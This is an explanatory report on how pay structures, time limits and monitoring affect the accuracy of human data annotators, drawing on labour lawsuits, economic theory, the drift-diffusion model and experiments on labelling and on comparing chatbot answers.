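Workers have made similar claims in court. A former Scale AI employee alleges that the company stops paying once a task's time runs out, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. A Surge AI annotator alleges that near-impossible time limits led to docked pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025). Scale says it works hard to pay people fairly, and Surge did not respond to the newspaper.

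Partway through a project, a client cut its time allowances for workers, including a communications specialist whom bianet calls Victoria. It also withheld pay for assignments that ran over and tripled the workforce. New tasks disappeared within seconds. Victoria had been billing twenty hours a week, but in her last two weeks she billed three hours in total. She left after a little over two months.

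Her account includes two kinds of pressure. The cap penalized her for finishing a task late, and with a larger workforce, others were claiming the next task while she was still working on hers. This competition gives an annotator a reason to hurry even when the current task is comfortably within its time limit.

Waiting adds to the pressure because most annotators aren't paid for it. In the union survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they received pay for this time. Someone who works the survey's median of 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour earns $435. Eight additional unpaid hours of waiting would lower that person's real rate to $11.76 an hour and make it more tempting to take as many tasks as possible when they appear.

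Piece rates can also discourage people from reading the instructions. Toxtli and colleagues point out that workers on Mechanical Turk earn nothing for the time they spend reading them. For an annotator who could be making $18 an hour, spending twenty minutes on new guidelines costs $6, the pay for four tasks in the example above.

Some platforms pay only for work they accept. Mindrift, which recruits people as AI tutors, pays for each accurately completed task, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025). This gives annotators a reason to be careful if they can tell what a reviewer will accept. Work there is also scarce. Tasneem, a South African worker, recalled people racing to post elephant emojis for a chance to join a project called Elephant.

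Bonuses for volume put more pressure on annotators than any of these basic rates. Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab told Reuters, citing interviews with workers, that Outlier had offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A person who slept for eight hours and took no breaks would have 4.8 minutes per task. If the bonus is all or nothing, the pressure is greatest near the end. Someone with 190 tasks finished and half an hour left must complete one every three minutes or lose the bonus.

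### Why rewarding speed can reduce care

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Many jobs require several kinds of effort, and an employer can measure some much better than others. If pay depends on what is easy to measure, workers shift effort towards it and away from the rest.

Annotators can put effort into working faster or more carefully. If both are equally tiring, they gain by shifting effort toward whichever raises their pay more. A vendor can count finished tasks exactly but sees very little of the care behind each one, so extra speed usually raises pay substantially, while extra care adds almost nothing. Annotators are then left with only other reasons to take care, such as pride in their work.

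The employer can respond by measuring care better, which raises *q*. If that is too difficult or expensive, Holmström and Milgrom's analysis implies that the employer should weaken the reward for speed, sometimes all the way to a fixed wage. They used this to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even where they could count output. They also considered assigning tasks with easily measured results to one group of people and tasks with hard-to-measure results to another. For instance, a vendor could pay one group a piece rate for drawing simple boxes around cars and another an hourly wage for comparing medical answers.

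The argument depends on speed and care competing for the same effort. Kognic, however, claims that the two go together. This may be true of learning, since an annotator can be both faster and more accurate after a month of practice. But on any given afternoon, the annotator's skill is fixed, and checking a dose takes time away from the next task.

### How large a penalty would deter hurrying

An employer might keep the piece rate and punish mistakes. To see how large the punishment must be, take an annotator who earns $1.50 a task and can work either at five minutes a task, for $18 an hour, or at nine minutes, for $10. Assume that the employer checks 5% of tasks and that hurrying raises the error rate from 10% to 25%. The extra chance of a detected error on each hurried task is

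0.05 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.0075,

or about 1 in 133. Hurrying saves four minutes, which are worth $1.20 at $18 an hour. A penalty therefore deters hurrying only if it is larger than

$1.20 ÷ 0.0075 = $160

for each detected error, more than the pay for 100 tasks.

The error rates and the checking rate are invented. The calculation assumes that checks catch every error and that the annotator knows these rates, cares only about money, and cannot predict which tasks the employer will check.

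The most important assumption is that annotators can spend the saved minutes on other work that pays $18 an hour and carries no such penalty. An annotator who spends them on more of the same tasks runs a greater risk of being caught. With a penalty of *P* dollars, that annotator earns 18 − 0.15*P* dollars an hour by hurrying and 10 − 0.033*P* by working carefully. The two are equal when *P* is about $69, which is still 46 times the pay for a task. If no other work is available, the saved minutes are worth nothing, and even a small penalty is enough to make hurrying pay less than careful work.

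The necessary penalty falls as the employer checks more tasks. Checking half of them instead of 5% would lower it from $160 to $16. Hidden test items are one way to check more work, but each one costs the employer money.

An annotator who is refused pay for a bad task loses only $1.50, far too little to outweigh the gain from hurrying in any of these cases except the last. A week's unpaid suspension would cost the median survey respondent about $435, which would be enough if it reliably followed a single detected error. But if annotators are suspended for slow work, the penalty encourages them to hurry. Most respondents did not find the metrics clear, so many may not know whether errors or slow work are more likely to get them suspended.

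### Experiments on pay and quality

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts offered Mechanical Turk workers different amounts to put sets of traffic camera images in the right order. Higher pay led workers to do more tasks but did not make them more accurate. Workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, and Mason and Watts suggested that this was why the extra money did not motivate them to take more care.

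This result fits part of the multitask argument, since paying for quantity increased it. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the result does not show that a higher piece rate makes work worse. Another experiment, with word puzzles, found that what workers were paid for mattered more than how much they were paid. Paying for each completed puzzle produced better work, for less money, than paying for each word found.

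In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested bonuses for good work. The bonuses improved proofreading if they were large enough to get people's attention, but made no difference on some other tasks. The researchers concluded that such payments help only where more effort can improve the result. For example, a bonus will not give an annotator the medical knowledge needed to spot a dangerous answer.

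They also found signs that workers expected the platform to reject very poor work even when nobody had mentioned a penalty. This expectation works like an extra fine in the $160 calculation, so real annotators may be more careful than the example predicts, at least until they learn that checks are rare.

In the most direct test of the multitask argument, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*) offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for each piece they produced. Workers whose basic pay was a flat wage produced considerably more, but quality fell sharply. Those already on piece rates produced only a little more, with no change in quality. If annotation works the same way, a volume bonus would harm quality most among annotators who had previously earned a plain hourly wage.

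Piece rates do not always reduce quality. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) examined an American company that replaced hourly wages with piece rates for fitting windscreens. Output per worker rose by 44%, and quality did not fall. The company could trace a badly fitted windscreen to the person responsible, who had to replace it without extra pay.

Holmström and Milgrom's argument predicts this outcome, because the company could measure care almost as well as speed. A wrong preference label is much harder to trace than a leaking windscreen, because it enters the training data along with many others and no customer complains about it. None of these experiments involved comparing chatbot answers under a time limit, so they support the direction of the effect in annotation but don't estimate its size.

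### Why employers monitor annotators

A vendor with tens of thousands of remote contractors has good reason to worry about false hours, and so do its clients. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that contractors must install time-tracking software so that the company can make sure they are not cutting corners. Even Salomons accepted the time tracking, because he expected people to cheat if they reported their own hours. He objected only to the productivity score.

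Insightful claims that its software prevents fraud that could cost Mercor up to $9 million a week. The page does not explain the estimate, and Insightful has an interest in a large number. Even Mercor's annualized gross revenue of $2 billion in June 2026 comes to only about $38 million a week, and $9 million would be almost a quarter of that. It is plausible that some workers report false hours, but this figure is not good evidence of the problem's scale.

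AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* provides independent evidence of another kind of fraud, a black market in European accounts for AI training work. One advertisement included a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. A buyer can work under the name of someone who passed the platform's tests. The client then gets labels from a person whose skills nobody has checked and who may be in a country the project was supposed to exclude.

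Scale's stated reasons for monitoring include identity checks, fraud prevention, accurate payment and the protection of confidential projects. It also says that workers know their pay rates before they accept a task, according to Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. Some of this can benefit annotators too, since an accurate record of hours can help an honest contractor in a pay dispute, and fraud leaves less work for everyone else.

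These reasons justify some kinds of monitoring better than others. Identity checks can reveal a borrowed account, and a timer can expose hours that nobody worked. Neither requires a score that falls when a person stops to read. Screenshots may help settle disputes about hours, but they also store private material. The Jerusalem Post reports that contractors sued over the exposure of screenshots and other sensitive data after a breach at Mercor, which denies wrongdoing.

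Vendors could also use the same records to find out when hurrying lowers quality. Insightful's system stores activity data alongside the finished work, so Mercor could compare the error rates of contractors who spend five minutes on a task with those of contractors who spend nine. The marketing page describes copying the habits of the top 10% of performers but does not specify whether "top" means the fastest or the most accurate.

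## What less time does to the accuracy of a judgement

People who decide faster usually make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The size of the effect depends on the task. An annotator can probably name a dog's breed from a clear photograph as well after one second as after a longer look. But if an annotator comparing responses skips a two-minute check of a drug dose, they may miss the only difference that mattered.

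### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model is a common mathematical account of the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Suppose an annotator is deciding which of two breeds a dog is. She takes in evidence bit by bit, and some of it is misleading, such as a shadow that makes an ear look pointed. The model keeps a running total that starts at zero, rises with evidence for the correct answer and falls with evidence for the wrong one. She answers correctly if the total reaches +*a* first, and wrongly if it reaches −*a* first.

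The drift, *v*, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct answer. It is high when the item is easy or the annotator is skilled. The noise, *s*, is the size of the random ups and downs along the way. The share of wrong answers is

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*av*/*s*²)),

and the average time to a decision is

mean time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*/*s*²),

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.

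The second formula follows from the first. The total grows by *v* per unit of time on average, so its average value at the moment of decision is *v* times the mean time. The total ends at *a* for every correct answer and −*a* for every wrong one, so its average is also *a*(1 − 2 × error rate). Setting these two expressions equal and dividing by *v* gives the mean time.

An annotator in a hurry settles for less evidence, which in the model means a lower threshold *a*. With *v* = *s* = 1, lowering *a* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean time from 0.76 to 0.23 units and raises errors from 12% to 27%. Extra care has diminishing returns, since raising *a* from 1 to 2 lowers errors to 2% but increases the mean time to 1.93 units.

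Time pressure is only one reason people speed up or slow down. In the table, both the drift and the threshold vary, while *s* stays at 1.

| Situation | Drift *v* | Threshold *a* | Errors | Mean time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful annotator | 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| Same annotator in a hurry | 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
| Annotator whose drift has doubled with practice | 2 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.19 |
| Careful annotator who is tired or has a harder item | 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.92 |

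The hurried annotator makes more than twice as many errors as the practised one but works at nearly the same pace, so a vendor that records only time per task cannot tell them apart.

In the model, the time needed to reach a given error rate is also proportional to 1/*v*², so an item with half the drift takes four times as long to judge equally well, 3.05 units instead of 0.76. Annotators also use their time better if they can choose when to stop. The careful annotator in the table takes 0.76 units on average and errs on 12% of items. If the software instead showed every item for exactly 0.76 units and she then picked the side with more evidence, she would err on 19%, because she would spend longer than necessary on some items and run out of time on others. This is another reason to apply a time allowance to the average rather than to each task.

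### Where annotation differs from the model

Psychologists mostly use this model for simple choices that take a second or two, in which evidence arrives at a steady rate. Reading is different, because the sentence that decides a preference comparison may come at the end. An annotator who stopped two-thirds of the way through would then have no evidence about that sentence, rather than noisy evidence.

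The formulas above fit research even less well, because half a search is often useless. In the earlier example, an annotator with five minutes to compare two 500-word answers has 48 seconds left after reading them once. If the better answer depends on a fact that takes 90 seconds to look up, she needs 342 seconds in all. Cutting the allowance from 300 seconds to 270 would make no difference to this item, since she has to guess in both cases, but raising it to 342 would let her get it right. Accuracy on such a task changes in steps, so the formulas would predict the loss at the wrong time limits.

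Some tasks have no correct answer for the evidence to favour. Two readers can study the same pair of short stories for an hour and still prefer different ones, perhaps more firmly than before. For these tasks, researchers can measure whether annotators agree with each other or with their own earlier choices, but neither measure is an error rate.

### Time limits on judging search results

Experiments with real annotators do not always find that time limits do harm. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had online workers judge how relevant documents were to a search topic, much as search quality raters do. They concluded that time limits improved the judgements, and that 25 to 30 seconds per document gave the best quality. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments behind this conclusion, which support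 it less firmly than its wording suggests.

In the first experiment, workers in the United States and India each judged eight documents on a four-point scale with no time limit. Half of the judgements took 13 seconds or less. The researchers combined several workers' judgements by majority vote and compared the result with expert judgements. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.50 for the American workers and 0.47 for the Indian workers. Workers did not spend longer on longer documents, which suggests that many scanned for a relevant passage instead of reading the whole text.

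In the second experiment, each document disappeared after a set time, though workers could still enter their judgement afterwards. Workers had 30 seconds for each of the first two documents, 15 for each of the next two, then 7 and finally 3. Kappa for the Americans was 0.43, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.39 in that order, and for the Indians 0.40, 0.43, 0.36 and 0.35. It was lowest at 3 seconds in both countries, even though the limits always came in the same order and workers had the most practice by then.

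For a fairer comparison with unlimited time, the third experiment reused the documents from the first and gave workers the same limit throughout. With at most 15 seconds, kappa was 0.49 for the Americans and 0.50 for the Indians, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 with no limit. This is decent evidence that a 15-second limit did no damage, but very weak evidence that it helped. The limit was also mild, since more than half of the judgements in the untimed experiment had taken less than 15 seconds.

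In the fourth experiment, the researchers fixed the total paid viewing time at about 150 seconds per document, which they could divide into many short looks or a few long ones. Workers had to look at the document for exactly the given time.

| Seconds per judgement | Judgements per document | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, Indian workers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 7.9 | 19 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
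| 10 | 15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 13.7 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 16.7 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 21.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The peak at 25 to 30 seconds comes from this experiment. The figures fluctuate considerably, and the longest times had the fewest judgements to combine, which could explain some of the decline after 30 seconds. When the researchers used three judgements at every time, quality again rose until about 30 seconds and then levelled off.

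Kappa was higher when workers had to stay for the full 30 seconds (0.61 for the Americans and 0.50 for the Indians) than in the third experiment, where 30 seconds was the maximum (0.47 and 0.48). The drift-diffusion model predicts the reverse for people who stop when they have enough evidence. A likely explanation is that paid workers often stop before they have enough. If so, the benefit came largely from making people wait, and the experiment gives little support for making them hurry.

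Workers did worst on two technical topics, ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning. Maddalena suggests that time limits may suit general topics better than scientific ones. Chatbot answers about medicines would count as scientific, and an annotator cannot judge them by scanning for a relevant passage.

### Time limits on looking at images

In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) tested much shorter times. They recruited 30 people to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. All 30 participants first studied examples and passed a test with no time limit. They then saw 250 photographs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds each, with ten people in each group. Each photograph then vanished, but participants could take as long as they liked to click on a breed.

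If two very similar terriers are counted as one breed, the groups were right 88.3% of the time with a tenth of a second, 97.8% with one second and 96.0% with 2.5 seconds. The first increase in time removed most of the errors, and the second brought no gain. The researchers wondered whether boredom explained the slightly lower score at 2.5 seconds, since people in that group could not answer early. With ten people in each group, it may also be chance.

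Accuracy fell more on difficult photographs than it did on average. When the dog was small in the frame, accuracy was 68.8% at a tenth of a second and 95.0% at one second. A client that looked only at the overall 88.3% would not know that the errors were concentrated in one kind of image. The harm from a time limit depends on which items people get wrong as well as how many. For a self-driving car, for example, correct labels matter more for distant pedestrians than for near ones.

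All 30 people worked under a time limit. For an untimed comparison, Lim and colleagues used an older dataset in which workers had sorted small images into broad categories such as frogs and trucks. They found no significant difference between those workers and their own one-second group. But the images, categories and recruitment platform were all different, so the comparison cannot rule out that the limit reduced accuracy.

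In the older data, 2,425 workers took longer on average over images they got wrong than over those they got right, and only 118 did the opposite. Hard images make people both slower and less accurate, as in the last row of the drift-diffusion table, so this pattern would appear even if every extra second helped. Lim and colleagues infer from it that people will get some images wrong however long they look, so limiting the time loses little. That is probably true of some images, but only an experiment that gives people different amounts of time for the same images can show whether extra time helps.

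The researchers proposed time limits to make pay fairer. A flat payment per task overpays some workers and underpays others because people work at different speeds, and giving everyone the same limit reduces this variation. Their limit applied only to the time spent looking and never cancelled anyone's pay. They warn against tasks that expire without payment, which workers on Outlier and Mechanical Turk have described, and note that a limit of several minutes on a long document would make it harder to take a break.

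It is unclear whether annotators mind such limits. *Counting on Consensus* cites the dog experiment, among others, for the claim that strict viewing limits reduce performance and satisfaction, but Lim and colleagues concluded from that experiment that workers preferred shorter limits. Their evidence is weak. The questionnaire measured how people generally feel, not how they felt about the task, and the reported test statistic of 737 is impossible, because it cannot exceed 29 with 30 independent participants. In their comments, six of the ten people in the fastest group complained that the photographs went by too quickly, and four of the ten in the slowest group wanted to move on sooner.

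Research on reading is somewhat closer than the dog and relevance experiments to the task of choosing between two long answers. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Walczyk and others in which students understood a text better under mild time pressure but worse under severe pressure. A little pressure may keep a reader's attention from wandering. The same could apply to annotators, though a student reading one text is in a different position from someone making their hundredth comparison of the week.

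### Practice

Annotators get faster as they learn a task, and they can do so without losing accuracy. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) summarises earlier findings that the time per label drops quickly at first and then levels off, while the labels become more reliable. The first experiment on search results had a similar pattern. Kappa for the American workers was 0.41 and 0.36 on their first two documents, and between 0.46 and 0.65 on the other six.

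Practice helps less when the item is hard. Räbiger and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the labels that 44 students had given to 500 tweets about an American presidential debate. Programs trained on easy tweets performed up to 6% better than those trained on difficult ones, provided the students had already labelled some tweets. The researchers took this as a sign that the labels on easy tweets were more reliable. However, they measured a tweet's difficulty partly by how much the students disagreed about it, so the result partly follows from that definition.

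A client that wants each new set of tasks done faster than the last, as the one with the cashierless shops did, can misread the effect of practice. A team that has become faster by learning can meet a somewhat tighter target without losing accuracy. Once the learning levels off, annotators can only go faster by lowering their threshold for deciding. New rules or a new type of item can also slow down even experienced annotators while they learn again.

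### Annotators who got faster without disagreeing more

Two studies from 2026 set no time limit but recorded how long annotators took. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The students labelled a training batch and then seven more batches, and the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch.

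Agreement also fell, from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, but it was stable between the first and second batches, when the students sped up most. The sharpest fall, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth, after their pace had levelled off. The gaps were also almost the same for tweets on which all three agreed, two agreed or nobody did. The researchers concluded that speed did not drive the decline.

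Practice is a better explanation than hurry for the early speed-up, given the timing of the batches. The comparison of individual tweets is less informative than it seems, because a student's fast labels may include both easy tweets, which produce agreement, and careless labels, which produce disagreement. Speed and agreement can then appear unrelated even though carelessness does harm. The time between two labels also includes any pause the student took.

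Agreement depended much more on whether the students had labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 that they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and ideas about borderline cases. But the students also labelled closest together in the first two batches, when they were fresh, and much further apart later, when they had tests and deadlines. Nobody assigned the schedule at random, so something other than working at the same time may explain why the early labels agreed.

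The second study used a task much closer to a preference comparison. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories written by AI models. They made six choices per pair, including which story they preferred overall. The students' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair.

The fastest student had to read two stories of about 500 words each. Reading every word in 108 seconds would require more than 550 words a minute, over twice the normal adult rate, and leave no time for the six choices. The researchers kept the student's answers because they came from a professional reader who worked at a steady pace and had little effect on the results. Excluding this student changed the models' win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points, compared with up to 4.1 points for some of the slower students.

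This check could not have caught even a student who chose at random. Overall, the seven students preferred the story from the newer kind of model, one trained to reason before it answers, in 55.2% of cases. A random chooser would pick it about 50% of the time. Removing such a person from a group of seven would raise the average from 55.2% to

(7 × 55.2 − 50) ÷ 6 ≈ 56.1%,

a change of 0.9 points, well inside the range that the researchers took as reassuring. The fast student may have been an excellent reader, but the stability of the average does not settle the matter. The students agreed with one another hardly more than chance would produce, and there was no correct answer to check them against.

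Both studies give good reason not to assume that a fast annotator is careless. They provide little evidence about time pressure, because the students chose their own pace. An annotator who takes nine seconds because she has already seen a thousand tweets is in a different situation from one who wants twenty seconds but is allowed only nine.

### Agreement under a deadline

*Counting on Consensus* warns that people with too little time make more superficial judgements, which may inflate agreement for the wrong reasons. Two hurried annotators who both judge answers by the same obvious feature, such as length, will often pick the same one. If they always follow that feature and it points to the wrong answer in 20% of pairs, they will agree every time and be wrong together 20% of the time. Two careful annotators who each independently made mistakes on 10% of pairs would agree on only 82%. A vendor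 that measures quality by agreement would prefer the hurried annotators.

The relevance and dog experiments could detect mistakes that annotators shared, because they compared annotators' answers with an independent standard. The Setswana and story studies measured agreement or the stability of an average, neither of which reveals such mistakes.

### Fatigue

A tired annotator may work slowly and still make more errors. In the model, fatigue lowers the drift, the rate at which evidence accumulates, so the time that was enough for a task in the morning can be too short by the end of a shift. Annotators who have to keep up the same hourly count can then do so only by deciding on less evidence.

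The Setswana study shows some signs of this, as the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and two of the three students had more runs of five or longer. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a drift into labelling on autopilot. A change in the mix of tweets could also have lengthened the runs, but agreement fell at the same time, which makes fatigue or boredom plausible.

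The seven students who compared stories had a week to do 60 comparisons. Three reported fatigue; one of them thought it would have changed their answers, and the other two thought it might have. The people who sorted photographs of dogs mostly kept up their accuracy over 250 images, but Lim and colleagues examined only five people in each group, and two of those with the shortest viewing time became less accurate partway through. None of these studies followed anyone through months of full-time shifts.

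### Which tasks can take a time limit

A time limit is least likely to do harm when the annotator can see all the evidence at once and most people finish well before the limit. Examples include recognising a large, clear object in a photograph and deciding whether a web page deals with a familiar topic. Annotators who take longer on such tasks are mostly distracted or stuck on items that nobody can settle. For these tasks, even a limit that is too short may be tolerable if several people label each item and their mistakes are independent.

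The same limit makes judgements less accurate when the important evidence is small, comes late or lies outside the task. Annotators may miss a pedestrian far from the camera or an error in the last paragraph of a long answer, and they may not have time to look up a dose. A rater with five minutes for a three-hour video may not reach the relevant scene, and adding more raters does not help if none of them has time to reach it.

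The harm from time pressure is harder to measure for subjective comparisons because they have no error rate. A developer can still show the same annotators some pairs again with no time limit and count how often their choices change. If annotators change their minds more often after a hurried first choice than after an unhurried one, this would indicate that the hurried label did not record their considered preference.

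Lim and colleagues recommend running preliminary trials to find a suitable time limit and letting people answer before it runs out. A vendor could run such a trial by randomly assigning annotators three, five or nine minutes for the same set of tasks and comparing their answers with those of experts who had no time limit. It should keep the results for easy and hard items separate, because an average over both can look acceptable even when accuracy on the hard items is poor.

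## Shortcuts annotators take when time is short

Annotators who run out of time tend to choose the longer answer or accept a label the software has already suggested, rather than pick an answer at random. These shortcuts often lead to the right answer. But when they don't, many annotators err in the same direction, so time pressure produces systematic errors as well as random ones.

The drift-diffusion model can represent this. Suppose that a first glance at two answers moves the starting point of the running total from zero to *x*, which is positive if the glance favours the better answer and negative if it favours the worse one. With the noise *s* set to 1, the chance of choosing the worse answer is

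error rate = (exp(−2*vx*) − exp(−2*va*)) / (exp(2*va*) − exp(−2*va*)).

The table uses a drift *v* of 1 and a first impression worth 0.3 units in either direction.

| Annotator | Errors when the first impression is right | Errors when it is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Careful (*a* = 1) | 6% | 23% |
| Hurried (*a* = 0.5) | 8% | 62% |

Time pressure makes little difference when an annotator's first impression is right. When it is wrong, a hurried annotator chooses the worse answer more than half the time, so adding more hurried annotators makes the majority vote less accurate. On such a pair, the majority of 25 careful annotators is wrong less than 1% of the time, while the majority of 25 hurried annotators is wrong almost 90% of the time. If the strength of the first impression were 0.1 units instead of 0.3, hurried annotators would choose the worse answer on 36% of the misleading pairs, and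 a majority vote would usually be right.

Flanagan and colleagues (2023) asked participants whether someone had broken a rule. Participants who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's wording than those who had to answer within 4 seconds, according to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025). Annotators face a similar question when they apply a written policy to a video, although few have to answer within 4 seconds.

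### Length, confidence and formatting

Annotators can see an answer's length and layout before reading it and judge its tone as they read, but checking whether it is true takes longer. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters scored chatbot answers first on presentation and then on qualities such as accuracy. They generally spent more time on the second step, even though they had already read the answers by then. An annotator who is short of time can save the most by cutting short the factual checks.

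*compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare chatbot answers. It lists several known biases in such comparisons, including preferences for longer answers and certain formatting. Another is prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the verdict too much. The researchers regard many of these biases as ordinary tendencies of human judgement, which makes them hard to remove during data collection. They also warn that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully.

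A confident tone can hide factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make several chatbots answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

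| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. The researchers' order is uncertain, because they checked only 300 answers across five styles. The cautious answers were also often shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. It is much clearer that the crowdworkers missed most of the errors, and missed the largest share in the assertive answers.

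Inattention does not explain this well. When Hosking and colleagues inserted answers to a different question in a related test, annotators rated them lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But the annotators also rated the misplaced answers as less factual, even though answering the wrong question does not make a true statement false. The researchers suspect that annotators form an overall impression first and let it influence their judgement of each type of error.

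The pay gave people a reason to hurry, although the experiment did not vary the time available. Crowdworkers earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. The median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the typical annotator spent less than 2 minutes and 46 seconds on a pair. The instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, which would have been hard to do thoroughly in that time.

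Length is harder to interpret than tone, because a longer answer may be better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested whether annotators could distinguish between answers prepared at set levels of quality, such as good and excellent. Direct comparisons took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring with a rubric took 4.73, and the comparisons were also better at recovering the intended levels. About 66% of the comparisons' success beyond chance was associated with length, but the higher-quality answers were generally longer, so the annotators may have recognised quality, length or both. The result suggests that quick judgements are not necessarily poor, but it does not show how annotators would do if the longer answer were merely padded.

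*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) examined how well people spotted errors in chatbot answers of different lengths. Longer answers took more time and effort to read, so the researchers could not tell whether differences in performance came from the amount of information, reading time or fatigue. They suggest that future experiments limit or record reading time.

People who take longer over a judgement are sometimes more accurate. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants decided whether pieces of content were true and whether an AI had written them. Judgements about truth were correct 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds, compared with 67.3% for faster ones. Slower judgements about AI authorship were correct 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for faster ones. The 47.8% is close to what guessing would produce, though it could also mean that fast judges followed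 a misleading cue. The researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance, and participants chose their own pace, so the faster ones may have been less interested.

There is therefore good evidence that visible cues influence annotators, and there are reasons to expect a stronger influence under time pressure. But none of these studies varied the time annotators had to judge the same answers, so they do not show that time pressure has this effect.

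### Accepting a suggested label

In pre-annotation, software fills in a label and the annotator corrects it if it is wrong. This makes the work faster, but it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, because an annotator who accepts the suggestion has nothing to enter.

Annotators can accept most of a program's suggestions without lowering quality if the program is accurate. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) had four annotators mark the grammatical structure of Czech sentences. For each text, two annotators corrected the output of a grammar-analysing program (a parser), and the other two started from scratch. Without any other aids, accuracy was 95.0% with the suggestions and 94.5% without them. Across the whole experiment, starting from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. The researchers estimated that suggestions and other aids together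 would save about 2,000 hours each time someone annotated two million words.

Annotators can make different mistakes with a parser's suggestions than without them, even if their accuracy is the same. Agreement on the grammatical labels rose from a kappa of 0.96 without suggestions to 0.99 with them, and Mikulová and colleagues attribute the increase to the parser's influence on the annotators' judgements. Both annotators may have accepted some of the parser's errors. The researchers could detect such errors because two other people had annotated each text from scratch. A vendor that gives every annotator the same suggestions would not have this check.

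The Czech annotators had a good parser and no imposed time limit. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when the suggestion is wrong and time is short. The researchers asked 47 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether students would pass a class. Participants first practised on 15 cases, and the researchers told them that an AI model was 85% accurate. They then saw the model's prediction alongside each student's details. In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction.

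Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in blocks that each person saw in a random order. They rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The extra time therefore helped them mainly where they had reason to reject the AI's prediction, and did not make them more suspicious of it in general.

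This is causal evidence, because Rastogi and colleagues controlled the time and randomised its order, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Their 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second, so 15 more seconds could raise the rate of disagreement by anywhere from 1.5 to 27 points.

A timer can have a similar effect even if nothing happens when it runs out. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. For each alien, some participants saw a 60-second countdown that turned red at zero and then went into negative numbers, but they could still take as long as they liked. This countdown resembles an average estimated time more than a strict deadline.

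The researchers defined overreliance as how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or not the best available. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. When the AI's advice appeared at the start, overreliance was 56% with timers and 51% without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). People also kept much of their speed after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions more alike.

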